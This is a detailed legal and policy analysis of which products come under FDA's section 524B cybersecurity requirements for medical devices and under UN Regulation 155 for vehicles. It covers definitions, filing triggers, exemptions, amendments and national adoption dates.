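At the April 2024 webinar, Christopher Gates of the engineering firm Velentium suggested that a standalone device with no communications of any kind would not be a cyber device, and asked whether FDA's general guidance would still cover it. Jessica Wilkerson, who led the agency's medical device cybersecurity team, did not rule on his example directly. She said that section 524B depends on the statutory definition, "including that ability to connect", while FDA's guidance covers all devices with software. Her answer and the text of the statute both support his conclusion.

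An oxygen concentrator that FDA (2025) cleared in November 2025 appears to be a device of this kind. It removes nitrogen from room air and supplies one to five litres of oxygen-rich gas a minute. A microprocessor controls it, and it has a display and alarms for problems such as low oxygen purity. The manufacturer, Foshan KYCARE, wrote in the 510(k) summary that the device had no external interfaces and therefore did not need a cybersecurity evaluation.

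The clearance is only weak evidence of how FDA classifies such devices. The company wrote the summary, which does not mention the cyber device definition and relies on 2014 guidance that FDA had replaced two years earlier. FDA noted in its clearance letter that the decision did not mean the device complied with the Act's other requirements. Even so, FDA cleared a device containing software after the manufacturer had openly declined to evaluate the device's cybersecurity, which would be surprising if reviewers had considered it a cyber device.

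Few reusable devices are likely to be this isolated. In November 2023, Hazelett told an FDA audience that staff generally expect a device with software to have some way of receiving updates, even if a technician has to visit. He made an exception for single-use devices, which a manufacturer could replace instead. A technician normally needs a connector to install an update, and on FDA's reading the connector makes the device a cyber device. A manufacturer that omits every connector to keep its product outside the definition may therefore have to replace the product if someone finds a serious flaw.

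The concentrator's software also had to be loaded at the factory, perhaps through a connector on the circuit board inside the case. It is unclear from FDA's list whether a connector counts if users must open the device to reach it.

There is also no official answer for a device whose ports the manufacturer disabled. AdvaMed suggested reduced documentation rather than an exemption, arguing that the attack surface would be "near-zero", as Hayes reported. FDA did not add the example to its interpretation of the definition, so a manufacturer cannot assume that reviewers will accept a shorter file.

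The statute may be more favorable to the manufacturer than AdvaMed's position. If a device has no radio and the manufacturer has removed the connectors or cut the circuits behind them, it seems to lack any ability to connect, like a device built without ports. A port that the manufacturer has only switched off in software or put behind a removable cover is different, because a technician or an attacker might make it usable again. FDA mentions disabling ports as an example of a feature that protects a device's critical functions, which suggests that it sees a disabled port as a security measure within a device that may still be covered.

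### How a manufacturer gets an answer

Manufacturers can send general questions to FDA's CyberMed mailbox, listed on the title page of the guidance. At the April 2024 webinar, FDA gave a separate mailbox, run by its Office of Product Evaluation and Quality, for questions about implementation or a particular submission.

At FDA's November 2023 webinar, Hazelett recommended that manufacturers with a question about a specific device either contact the team that reviews it or file a Q-Submission, a formal request for the agency's feedback that manufacturers often use before a premarket submission. Since reviewers consider the whole threat surface, a useful request would describe every connector and radio, what each can exchange data with, and how the device receives updates. For a disabled port, it would also explain what someone would have to do to re-enable it.

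The manufacturer of a sealed device probably has the most to gain from asking FDA whether section 524B applies. If it assumes the section does not apply and FDA disagrees, the agency may put its 510(k) on hold until it supplies the missing documents. If it assumes the section does apply, it may take on a duty to provide patches for a device it deliberately made very hard to update.

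## The filings and dates that activate section 524B

A device that meets all three criteria brings duties under section 524B only when someone submits one of five kinds of application for it. The U.S. Code identifies the five by section number, and FDA matches the numbers to these routes:

| Submission | When a manufacturer uses it |
|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale |
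| Premarket approval application (PMA) | The device is in the highest-risk class and needs its own evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| Product development protocol (PDP) | The manufacturer and FDA agree in advance how to develop and test a device that would otherwise need a PMA |
| De Novo request | The device is a new type of low or moderate risk, with no equivalent on sale |
| Humanitarian device exemption (HDE) | The device is for a rare disease or condition |

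FDA applies section 524B to the shorter "special" and "abbreviated" forms of the 510(k), and to the supplements that manufacturers file when they change a device with a PMA or an HDE.

The duty falls on whoever files, so an American importer that files the 510(k) for a foreign factory's pump would have to provide the patches, even if it has never seen the pump's source code.

### The start date and the grace period

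Section 524B became law on 29 December 2022 and took effect 90 days later, on 29 March 2023. It applies only to submissions filed on or after that date, regardless of when FDA decides on them. If one company filed for a pump on 28 March 2023 and a competitor filed for a similar pump the next day, only the competitor would have had to provide a software bill of materials, even if FDA cleared both pumps on the same day.

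Manufacturers had three months to prepare. On 30 March 2023, FDA (2023) announced that until 1 October it would generally not issue a "refuse to accept" decision, which turns a submission away before review, solely because section 524B information was missing. It would instead work with the manufacturer during the review. FDA issued this policy without consulting the public first because it considered consultation not feasible. The legal duty still applied, so a manufacturer that filed in June 2023 was already required to provide the documents and could still receive questions about them.

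The grace period ended on the day that almost all 510(k)s had to start using the eSTAR template, under which a submission with an incomplete cybersecurity section is put on hold. In April 2024, Hazelett said that some PMA supplements did not yet use the template, including 30-day notices, which report manufacturing changes. For these, FDA could consider accepting a summary of the security information, though it might still ask for all of it.

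### Changes to a device already on sale

Rules older than section 524B determine which device changes need a filing. Generally, a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer records smaller changes in its own files. If a change needs a 510(k) or a supplement, section 524B applies to that filing, even if the change has nothing to do with software.

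A manufacturer can repair the most exposed part of an old device without activating section 524B, while a new sterilisation method may activate it, which can look backwards. At the FDA webinar in April 2024, Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, through which health companies share information about threats, recalled FDA's position that updates made only for cybersecurity did not need a submission, and asked whether section 524B had changed that. Hazelett replied that the section did not directly change whether a modification needs review. Requiring a filing for every security patch would leave patients exposed for longer because of the wait.

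The documentation FDA requires depends on the type of change. Changes that may affect cybersecurity need the full documentation, including the threat model. FDA's examples are new authentication or encryption algorithms, new connectivity features and a different mechanism for updating software. Hazelett added that changes to how users log in could also count.

Changes in materials or sterilisation are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and FDA treats a new algorithm the same way if the software's architecture and connections stay as they were. For these, the manufacturer supplies:

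- its plan for handling vulnerabilities, or, if FDA already has one, a reference to it and a summary of any changes;
- a description of whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, and of how the manufacturer fixed any vulnerabilities with uncontrolled risk since the last authorisation;
- a full software bill of materials.

The filing no longer includes a threat model. The manufacturer still has to keep the device secure and patch it, because FDA has reduced only the evidence it asks for. FDA also intends to consider known security concerns whatever the change is, so it would still consider a published flaw in a device whose only change is a new plastic casing.

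These lighter requirements date from the final guidance FDA (2025) announced on 27 June 2025. Before that, a manufacturer that changed only the labelling of a cleared cyber device, in a way that needed a 510(k), had to send the full set. Hazelett attributed this to the statute's wording, which covers all submissions. The draft guidance recommended a summary of how every change since the last authorisation had affected cybersecurity, including changes the manufacturer had recorded only internally. FDA dropped this in the final version, so when a device returns with a new material, the agency may learn little about a series of small software changes beyond what it can infer from the list of components.

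### A pump from 2019, altered in 2026

Suppose that in 2019 FDA cleared an insulin pump that contains firmware and takes commands from a phone over Bluetooth. In 2026 its manufacturer is considering a security patch, a new plastic for the insulin reservoir, and a feature that updates the firmware through the phone.

The patch only corrects a flaw in the Bluetooth software. It probably needs no 510(k), in which case section 524B still does not apply to the pump.

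The new plastic touches the insulin, and the manufacturer decides that it could significantly affect safety. It files a 510(k), and section 524B applies to the pump for the first time. The manufacturer can use the reduced documentation, but this saves less work than it would for a newer pump. It has no earlier plan to refer to, so it must write one. It must also list the pump's software components, which it may have assembled from several suppliers before 2019. It does not have to include a threat model. But if someone has published a serious attack on the Bluetooth link that the manufacturer has not fixed, the manufacturer should describe it, and FDA could delay the new reservoir because of it.

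The update feature changes the pump's connections and its update mechanism, so it needs the full documentation. The threat model would have to cover the server that sends the firmware and the phone that relays it. If the manufacturer combines the plastic change and the update feature in one submission, it must supply the full documentation for that submission, as Hazelett confirmed for mixed changes.

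The statute is less clear about pumps that patients already own. It requires patches for "the device", which could mean only the version in the new submission. FDA recommends that the manufacturer account in its plan for differences between the versions in use, including models no longer sold, and assess each vulnerability for all of them.

### Devices that never need a filing

FDA sorts devices into three classes according to the controls they need. Most devices in class I, the lowest, and some in class II can go on sale without a 510(k). According to FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*, notices published between April 2017 and October 2026 removed the requirement for 429 product codes (FDA's labels for types of device), 363 of them in class II. The total number of exempt types is larger because this count leaves out earlier exemptions and those FDA granted on petition. In June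 2026, FDA (2026) announced that it also intended to exempt certain devices it had never classified.

Many exempt products have no software, but some do. In June 2025, FDA exempted clinical electronic thermometers. If a connected thermometer falls within the exemption, its manufacturer does not have to submit a vulnerability plan or software bill of materials to FDA, even though FDA regards such low-risk devices as a possible route for attacks on other devices.

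FDA can limit a 510(k) exemption to particular devices within a type, and the exemption covers only devices with existing or reasonably foreseeable characteristics of that type. A manufacturer that adds a radio to a type of device that has never had one might therefore need a 510(k). The case for requiring one would be weak for thermometers, since connected models are already common.

A 510(k) exemption could remove a whole group of connected products from section 524B. The software company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt several types of radiology software, including programs that help doctors detect cancer in scans. According to FDA (2025), the exemption would have applied to manufacturers that already had a 510(k) for similar software and followed a post-market plan. Their later products would not have needed a 510(k), so section 524B would not have applied to them.

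FDA considers four factors when it decides whether to exempt a class II device:

- whether the device has a significant history of false claims or inherent risks;
- whether the characteristics it needs to work safely are well established;
- whether users would notice a harmful change in time, or the change would not materially increase the risk;
- whether changes would be likely to put it in a different class.

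These factors are better suited to accidents and wear than to attacks. A well-understood device can still be easy to tamper with, and an attacker may hide the attack from users.

A type of device could also leave section 524B because FDA missed a deadline, since the law treats a petition as granted if the agency does not respond within 180 days. Harrison.ai submitted its petition on 22 October 2025, and FDA denied it within the deadline, in a letter dated 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

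FDA pointed manufacturers to predetermined change control plans instead of an exemption, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new filing. For a cyber device, this leaves a much smaller gap in section 524B's coverage than an exemption would, because the plan goes through a submission that activates the section.

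### Devices that were already in use

Section 524B does not apply to devices whose manufacturers filed before 29 March 2023 and have not filed since. *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), confirms this. No public count of these devices seems to exist. The closest figures come from a September 2022 FBI notice, which GAO cites. As of January 2022, 53% of connected medical devices and other internet-connected equipment in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities, and medical devices had an average of 6.2 vulnerabilities each.

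The 53% includes equipment that is not medical, and it does not show how many of the devices could be patched. A known vulnerability has not necessarily been exploited. GAO reported that, in the health department's view, the available data did not show that medical devices were a common route for attacks on hospitals. The figures suggest that hospitals had many vulnerable devices before the law took effect, and the law did not require manufacturers to submit those devices to FDA again.

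Section 524B left intact FDA's general authority over safety and effectiveness, which extends to devices it had already cleared or approved. According to GAO, FDA can direct manufacturers to tell users about vulnerabilities and fix them, and it may take enforcement action if they do not. FDA officials told GAO that they had not identified a need for further authority.

FDA can act on a flaw once it knows about one, but it cannot use section 524B to demand a list of the software in a 2015 monitor. It would need that list to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects the monitor. Patches also help only if hospitals install them, and Healthcare IT News' *It's time FDA and CISA update their medical device agreement, says GAO* noted that FDA does not regulate how health systems use their devices.

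### Trials, biologics and drugs

The list of five submissions also leaves out devices in clinical trials. A manufacturer may need an investigational device exemption to test an unapproved device on patients, but this exemption is not a marketing application. The patching duty therefore does not protect a volunteer with an experimental connected implant. For these trials, FDA recommends a limited set of documents, including a software bill of materials and diagrams of how the system connects and receives updates, and a consent form that mentions cybersecurity risks. A threat model "could be helpful to submit", but FDA does not specifically recommend one.

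FDA justifies the lighter treatment by saying that benefits and risks balance differently in a trial, and it warns that approving a trial does not rule out security questions later. The lighter treatment seems reasonable for a short trial with a few patients, but it is harder to justify for an implant that volunteers will carry for years.

The list also excludes products that reach the market through a biologics licence or a new drug application. For example, if the manufacturer of a prefilled injector that reports each dose over Bluetooth files only a drug application, section 524B does not apply to that filing. An injector with the same electronics sold separately from the drug could need a 510(k) and be subject to the section.

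### What the guidance covers

FDA's guidance partly fills these gaps. It covers submissions for biologics licences and for trials of devices and drugs, and it generally applies to the device part of a combination product such as the injector. It also covers devices that need no submission, so in FDA's view the manufacturer of an exempt thermometer should still model the threats to it.

FDA won't see that threat model before the thermometer goes on sale. The agency has more leverage through its quality management rules, which bind most manufacturers whether or not they file anything. Since February 2026, these rules have incorporated an international standard that requires risk management, and FDA treats cybersecurity as part of compliance. An inspector could therefore ask how the company dealt with security risks, though some low-risk devices are also exempt from much of the quality rules.

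### The power to exempt devices by list

Subsection (d) lets FDA narrow section 524B by publishing a list of exempt devices. It sets no criteria and no comment period, whereas exempting a class II device from 510(k) on petition requires 60 days for public comment and a finding that the filing is unnecessary. Unlike a 510(k) exemption, a place on the list would remove only section 524B's requirements, and the device would still go through premarket review.

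FDA does not appear to have published such a list as of December 2026, and its guidance on who must comply does not mention one. It has instead reduced the documents needed for particular changes.

FDA can use this power only to remove devices from section 524B, and any requirements it added by regulation would apply only to manufacturers that file one of the five submissions. To bring a 510(k)-exempt thermometer under the section, FDA would probably have to require a 510(k) for it again. Congress would have to add to the list of filings to cover the drug-filled injector.

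## Vehicle categories and the control-unit condition in Regulation 155

Paragraph 1.1 of UN Regulation No. 155 sets a much shorter test than section 524B. The Regulation applies to any vehicle in category L, M, N or O that has at least one electronic control unit. Category L covers two- and three-wheelers and quadricycles, M covers passenger vehicles, N covers goods vehicles and O covers trailers.

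A vehicle's ability to connect to the internet, or to anything else, does not affect whether Regulation 155 applies. A trailer manufacturer, unlike a pump manufacturer, can therefore tell whether its product is covered before studying any connections. This avoids disputes like the one over serial ports, but it also means that some vehicles an attacker could hardly reach need a full assessment.

Regulation 155 does not define "electronic control unit", the term this test depends on. The usual engineering meaning settles most cases, and a brake controller clearly counts. A sealed tracker that reports a trailer's position is harder to classify, because engineers often call such a device a telematics control unit although it controls nothing on the trailer. If the tracker doesn't count and the trailer has no other electronics, the trailer is outside the Regulation even though it is online all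 day.

### From the 2021 wording to Supplement 3

The condition used to vary by category. The 2021 wording went out of date on 10 January 2025, when an amendment called Supplement 3 took effect. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), still gives that wording on its web page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, last updated in May 2026.

| Category | 2021 wording | Supplement 3 |
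|---|---|---|
| M and N, passenger and goods vehicles | All | With a control unit |
| O, trailers | With a control unit | With a control unit |
| L6 and L7, quadricycles | Only with automated driving of Level 3 or above | With a control unit |
| L1 to L5, two- and three-wheelers | None | With a control unit |
| R, S and T, agricultural trailers, towed equipment and tractors | None | None |

At Level 3, a vehicle drives itself in certain conditions but the driver must take over when it asks.

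Supplement 3 puts all four categories in one list and ends the sentence with "if fitted with at least one electronic control unit". The condition most naturally applies to the whole list, because a comma separates it from the last item. If it applied only to trailers, the regulation would also cover mopeds with no electronics, and their manufacturers would have to assess cyber risks that do not exist.

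The drafting history gives some support to a third reading, in which cars and lorries remain in scope whether or not they have a control unit. Supplement 3 was meant to add category L, and nobody seems to have argued for narrowing M or N. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises an informal proposal from 2023 that applied the condition to L and O only.

British officials nevertheless follow the text as it stands. According to a June 2026 VCA paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), passenger cars, goods vehicles and trailers may all fall outside the Regulation if they lack control units. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a UK paper from April describes the scope as every subcategory of L, M, N and O "with electronic control units". Both papers come from one country, so they are evidence of how an authority reads the sentence, not of an agreed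 interpretation. The interpretation matters little for ordinary cars and lorries, since almost every new one has several control units.

Approval authorities currently decide case by case whether a vehicle is in scope. When they decide it is not, they must record their reasons so that the vehicle stays out of scope for as long as its whole-vehicle approval lasts. The VCA suggested formalizing this by letting manufacturers obtain an approval for an out-of-scope vehicle without meeting the technical requirements. It cited Regulation 10, which already allows approvals for vehicles on which certain equipment is not relevant. The UN's informal working group on vehicle cybersecurity deferred the idea to a separate workshop in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

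### Why motorcycles are in and tractors are out

GRVA, the UNECE working party on automated and connected vehicles, prepares amendments to the Regulation. The first version nearly covered tractors. In May 2023, the British expert recalled that category T was still in square brackets, which mark undecided text, in March 2020. Delegates removed it at the last minute to reach agreement in a short session at the start of the pandemic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Comparison between UN R155 and the EU Cyber-Resilience Act* (2023).

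For motorcycles, the International Motorcycle Manufacturers Association (IMMA) asked in 2020 for time to review the matter. In January 2022, the British expert gave another reason for leaving out category L, saying that its vehicles were unlikely to be connected. Assumptions about connectivity therefore influenced which categories the test lists, even though the test itself ignores connectivity.

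GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records that at the January 2022 session, CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, acknowledged that some farm vehicles already received software updates over the air. The British expert pointed out that many new tractors were connected and automated. Germany added that tractors drive themselves in fields, also use public roads, and are hard to stop because of their high torque. It suggested including them in Regulation 155 after a five-year transition, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands agreed.

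CEMA had opened the discussion by arguing that farm vehicles differ from lorries despite their similarities. It was also trying to have them removed from Regulation 156, a companion rule on software updates that covers categories M, N, O, R, S and T. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2020), CEMA had argued in an earlier proposal that the farm categories were included unintentionally. Italy and Spain supported CEMA, but GRVA kept the categories in Regulation 156 and planned a road map for adding them to Regulation 155.

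Opponents then gained an alternative in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements in general. CEMA preferred the Act for tractors. One of its better arguments was that some variants of its members' vehicles do not belong to category T, so a company could have to follow two regulations for similar machines. Agriland's *CEMA voices concerns over cybersecurity regulations for vehicles* explains that the UN categories do not include self-propelled farm machinery.

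Germany compared the two laws and concluded that the Act was the wrong instrument for agricultural vehicles. It also found it remarkable that Regulation 155 covered trailers but not tractors. Italy saw no great difference in strictness and proposed to freeze the discussion until the EU had adopted the Act. Germany objected that a freeze would decide the question, because the Act would apply to any product without cybersecurity rules of its own. GRVA also noted that the Act has no force outside the EU, which seems to be the strongest point against CEMA's preference.

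In September 2023, France and the United Kingdom proposed giving Regulation 155 the same scope as Regulation 156. The French representative said that GRVA had never heard a technical argument against the extra categories. He also stressed that adding a category would not make the Regulation compulsory for those vehicles, whereas leaving it out prevented manufacturers who wanted an approval from getting one.

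GRVA agreed to add category L to Regulation 155, even though Regulation 156 does not cover it, and postponed adding the farm categories, which Regulation 156 does cover. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, supported adding the farm vehicles. Spain, Italy and CEMA opposed this, and Japan and Denmark were neutral.

The main difference between the two cases was that motorcycle makers asked to join Regulation 155 to avoid a second set of rules, while tractor makers resisted it for much the same reason. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) summarises a paper in which IMMA argued that the Cyber Resilience Act might not suit motorcycles and that Regulation 155 was available and proven. Italy opposed adding tractors but co-sponsored the formal proposal to add category L with France, the United Kingdom and IMMA, according to the same source.

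CEMA had offered a compromise that would cover categories R, S and T only for vehicles with an automated driving system of Level 3 or higher. This resembled the 2021 rule for quadricycles, which GRVA was abandoning at the same session. The compromise would have covered a tractor that ploughs without supervision but not a connected tractor with a person at the wheel, although a forged command to the latter's brakes could be just as dangerous on a public road. Few trailers or pieces of towed equipment could have met the condition, because they do not drive themselves.

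UNECE's agenda for January 2024 still listed the farm categories for further discussion. A later agenda, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, made that discussion depend on "new documents, if any", and none of the papers GlobalAutoRegs lists for the first half of 2026 covers the farm categories. Germany's warning about a freeze has therefore largely come true. According to CEMA, which has written its own guidance for manufacturers, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply to agricultural vehicles from December 2027.

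### What Supplement 4 would change

In September 2026, GRVA adopted a proposal (GRVA/2026/28) to clarify the scope of Regulation 155. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) reports that GRVA sent it forward as draft Supplement 4. It will take effect only if the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (GRVA's parent body) and the committee that administers the 1958 Agreement both approve it. They are due to consider it in March 2027.

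"Scope" is a slightly misleading word for the change. GRVA/2026/28 appears to be the official version of a draft that GRVA discussed in May, and the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* mentions no amendment to paragraph 1.1. The categories and the control-unit condition would stay as they are. The draft instead adds two exceptions to paragraph 8, which deals with changes to a vehicle type, for equipment that a vehicle manufacturer installs:

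- equipment whose own cybersecurity risk is negligible, if it connects only through an approved interface and does not affect the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system;
- standard domestic, business or industrial equipment that connects to the vehicle only for power, if it is unmodified and meets the regional and national cybersecurity rules that apply to it.

Such equipment would need no further assessment, but the manufacturer would have to list it in the approval documents. For example, if a refrigerator in a delivery van only draws power from the van, the manufacturer would not have to reassess the van because of it. On a literal reading, this holds even for a refrigerator with Wi-Fi and a phone app, if it meets the rules for such appliances. The reason is presumably that an attacker who takes over the refrigerator has no data link to the brakes.

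The exception for negligible risk needs more judgement, and the summary of the draft gives no measure of "negligible". In the same session, GRVA adopted companion guidance, mostly about converted vehicles. Under the version first submitted, manufacturers were expected to describe what the added equipment does, how it connects, and why its risk is negligible.

The Regulation would, for the first time, use the nature of a connection to decide what needs assessment, but only for added equipment. A trailer with an isolated brake controller would still need the full assessment, even though the case for exempting it can be almost as strong as the case for exempting the refrigerator.

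### Vehicles without drivers

Amendments to other UN vehicle rules have begun to mention categories X and Y, which are for vehicles without a driver or manual driving controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R163* summarises a proposal to extend Regulation 163, on vehicle alarms, to both categories. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* (2026), would clarify that the emergency-braking rules in Regulation 131 do not apply to them.

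Regulation 155 doesn't mention categories X and Y. When GRVA reviewed its regulations for automated vehicles in January 2026, the main proposal amended eleven of them but not Regulation 155, and the draft Supplement 4 doesn't add X and Y either. Since paragraph 1.1 lists only L, M, N and O, a driverless shuttle that an authority classifies as X or Y seems to be outside the Regulation, however many control units it has. This is odd, because in the 2021 wording automation was what brought a quadricycle into scope.

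The exclusion of automated vehicles outside categories M and N may not be intended. The informal working group is reviewing the cybersecurity provisions in the separate UN regulation on automated driving systems, which could cover some of the same ground. The United Kingdom has also proposed adding threats to Annex 5 for cases in which an attacker reaches an automated vehicle through the company that operates it. This suggests that Regulation 155 is expected to apply to automated vehicles, though the proposal would be useful even if the regulation covered only those in categories M and N.

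### What the Regulation leaves to other law

Paragraphs 1.2 and 1.3 preserve other laws on matters that a manufacturer might otherwise claim Regulation 155 had settled. They do not affect which vehicles are in scope.

Paragraph 1.2 preserves UN, regional and national rules on privacy and on who may access a vehicle's data, functions and resources, and under what conditions. If a national law entitles independent garages to a car's diagnostic data, for example, the manufacturer must still protect the diagnostic connection against attackers, and it could require garages to identify themselves if the access law allows that. But it could not cite Regulation 155 as a reason to refuse them the data. Such a law therefore limits the protections the manufacturer can choose after its threat analysis.

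Paragraph 1.3 preserves rules on the cybersecurity of replacement parts and components, both physical and digital, including how they are developed and installed. The VCA explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain an approval under Regulation 155. A company that makes replacement brake controllers therefore has no duty under it to analyse how someone could attack them. Vehicle manufacturers must still manage the risks from their own suppliers, and may pass requirements on to them by contract. The United Kingdom has proposed a separate approval for components. The August 2026 version of the proposal is limited to components that connect only to power or read data through existing approved interfaces, and the working group is still discussing it.

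Paragraph 7.2.2.4, on monitoring, contains a cross-reference that no longer fits. It requires that a manufacturer's ability to detect attacks from vehicle data "respect paragraph 1.3" and the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly on consent. Paragraph 1.3 now covers replacement parts, while data access and privacy are in paragraph 1.2. The reference is probably left over from the numbering before Supplement 3. The practical risk is small because the requirement to respect privacy rights doesn't depend on the cross-reference.

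### Five vehicles

An ordinary car is in scope under both the 2021 wording and the present one, because it belongs to category M and its engine and anti-lock brakes each have a control unit. A hand-built car with a carburettor and purely mechanical brakes was also in scope in 2021, simply as a passenger vehicle. Under the present wording, if the control-unit condition applies to the whole list, the authority could record that the car has no control unit and exclude it.

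A company might sell a goods trailer in two versions. One has mechanical brakes that work as the trailer pushes against the towing vehicle's hitch. The other has a control unit that manages the brakes using signals sent by cable from the lorry. The two versions are separate vehicle types because they differ in the essentials of their electronics, and only the version with the control unit is in scope. An attacker would probably have to get at the cable or go through the lorry to affect that version's brakes, but the risk assessment would have to establish this.

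The 2021 wording excluded mopeds (category L1), even those with a phone app and a mobile data connection. Since January 2025, mopeds have been in scope if they have an electronic control unit. This includes electric mopeds, which have a motor controller, and petrol models with computer-controlled fuel injection. A basic moped with a carburettor may be out of scope, but this could be disputed because some ignition modules are simple timing circuits and others contain a processor. For category L types first approved before 1 July 2029, a manufacturer that could not have developed the design under a certified management system may instead show that it adequately considered cybersecurity during development. The EU is making the Regulation compulsory for category L from December 2027, except for certain cycles designed to pedal (IGARR, *Adoption of cybersecurity rules for L-category vehicles*,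 2025).

Regulation 155 does not cover tractors, which belong to category T, even if they have control units or satellite steering that lets them work a field without help. If a tractor permits software updates, Regulation 156 can apply to how its manufacturer manages them, but Regulation 155 does not require the manufacturer to assess who might attack the tractor.

CEMA pointed out in 2022 that all-terrain vehicles can belong to either category L, which includes mopeds, or category T, which covers tractors. It complained that Regulation 156 therefore applied to those in category T but not to those in category L. Under Regulation 155, the reverse is now true: an all-terrain vehicle in category L needs a risk assessment for approval if it has a control unit, while one in category T with identical electronics does not.

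## How Regulation 155 becomes binding, and for which vehicles

A vehicle that meets the scope test in paragraph 1.1 can receive an approval under Regulation 155, but the Regulation does not require its manufacturer to apply for one. That requirement comes from the law of the country or region where the manufacturer wants to sell the vehicle. For example, neither the EU nor Great Britain requires the goods trailer with electronic brakes to have this approval.

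Under the UN's 1958 Agreement, countries that apply the Regulation must accept vehicles that another Contracting Party has approved, even if their own law does not yet require that approval, according to *GB type approval scheme*, the Department for Transport's consultation on making Regulation 155 compulsory in Britain. Britain accepted approved cars from 2021 but did not require approval for any car until June 2026.

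### The European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), on general vehicle safety, makes Regulation 155 compulsory for cars and buses (category M) and vans and lorries (category N). Since 6 July 2022, national authorities have had to refuse approval to any new type of vehicle in these categories that does not comply. Since 7 July 2024, they have also had to refuse registration to new vehicles that do not comply, including newly built examples of older models. The second requirement caused manufacturers more trouble because it applied to cars they had designed before the Regulation existed.

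The EU's table has no entry for trailers. The Department for Transport explains that the EU considers the threat to them low, and the department agrees. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act excludes products to which Regulation 2019/2144 applies, and that regulation covers trailers for matters such as brakes and lighting. A trailer with a connected brake controller therefore seems to be outside the Act and not required to meet Regulation 155.

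The same table does mark components and separate technical units (parts with their own approval), but Regulation 155 has no procedure for approving a part. Britain decided not to copy the entry for these parts, which the Department called "not technically feasible".

Manufacturers that build cars and vans in small series had longer to comply in the EU. The VCA gives 6 July 2024 as the date for new small-series approvals and 7 July 2026 for existing ones, with the same dates for special purpose vehicles such as ambulances and motorhomes.

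### Great Britain

Britain made Regulation 155 compulsory through a statutory instrument that came into force on 13 November 2025. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) gives 1 June 2026 as the first compulsory date, for new types of complete vehicles and of base vehicles that another company will finish.

The government had first proposed February 2026. Of the 30 respondents to its consultation, 24 supported compulsory approval for cars and goods vehicles, but many thought the dates were too early. Manufacturers without an existing approval said the work was technically complex, and some feared that the VCA could not process applications in time. The Department for Transport moved the first three dates back by four months.

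| Vehicles | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| New types of car, bus, van and lorry | 6 July 2022 | 1 June 2026 |
| All new cars, buses, vans and lorries | 7 July 2024 | 1 June 2027 |
| Vehicles that a second manufacturer completes | No separate date | 1 June 2028 |
| Special purpose vehicles | 6 July 2024 for new approvals, 7 July 2026 for existing ones | 7 July 2029 |
| Cars and vans in small series | 6 July 2024 for new approvals, 7 July 2026 for existing ones | Not compulsory |
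| Trailers | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Motorcycles, mopeds and quadricycles | 11 December 2027 for new types, 11 June 2029 for existing ones | Interim scheme follows the EU |

Until June 2027, a British dealer can therefore still register a new car of an older type that has no cybersecurity approval. The Department expected few such cars, because most manufacturers sell the same models in both markets.

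The British small-series scheme allows 250 or 500 vehicles, depending on the category. Most respondents supported exempting it because the costs would fall heavily on small companies and the risk would be minimal. The risk argument is reasonable for an attack on a manufacturer's server, which could reach every connected vehicle, because a small fleet limits the damage, but it is less convincing for an attack on one particular car.

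The exemption does not cover the medium series, which is for car and van models with fewer than 1,500 units a year. One manufacturer wanted the requirement to apply in that series only to vehicles with a certain level of driver assistance or automation, as it said the EU did for small series. The Department replied that the British medium series corresponds to Scheme II of the EU's small-series rules, which does not restrict the requirement in this way.

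Individual approval, the route for kit cars and for vehicles that people import singly, is also exempt.

### Japan, South Korea, the United States and China

Japan, a Contracting Party, made Regulation 155 compulsory in July 2022 for new models that can receive software updates over the air, and later for other models.

South Korea also belongs to the 1958 Agreement, but its manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for type approval. The country amended its Motor Vehicle Management Act to require manufacturers to have a certified cybersecurity management system. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and manufacturers have until August 2027 for models already on sale.

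The United States is outside the 1958 Agreement and does not recognise UN approvals. Manufacturers there certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which deals specifically with cybersecurity. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recommends a risk assessment in its voluntary guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, last revised in 2022. An American car maker therefore has no general federal duty to produce a threat model for a new car. NHTSA can still act on a security flaw that amounts to a safety defect. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over its mobile data connection.

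China is also outside the Agreement, but it has its own compulsory standard, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to existing types from January 2028. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles, and trailers with at least one control unit, which is close to the scope of Regulation 155 as worded in 2021. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system and a risk assessment, but it adds specific technical requirements and test methods, whereas Regulation 155 leaves most of the testing to the judgement of the manufacturer and the authority.

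### Motorcycles, e-bikes and tractors

When the UN added category L vehicles to the scope of Regulation 155, EU law did not yet refer to the new version. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1455* (2025) added the reference. New types must comply from 11 December 2027 and existing types from 11 June 2029. The Cyber Resilience Act also starts to apply on 11 December 2027.

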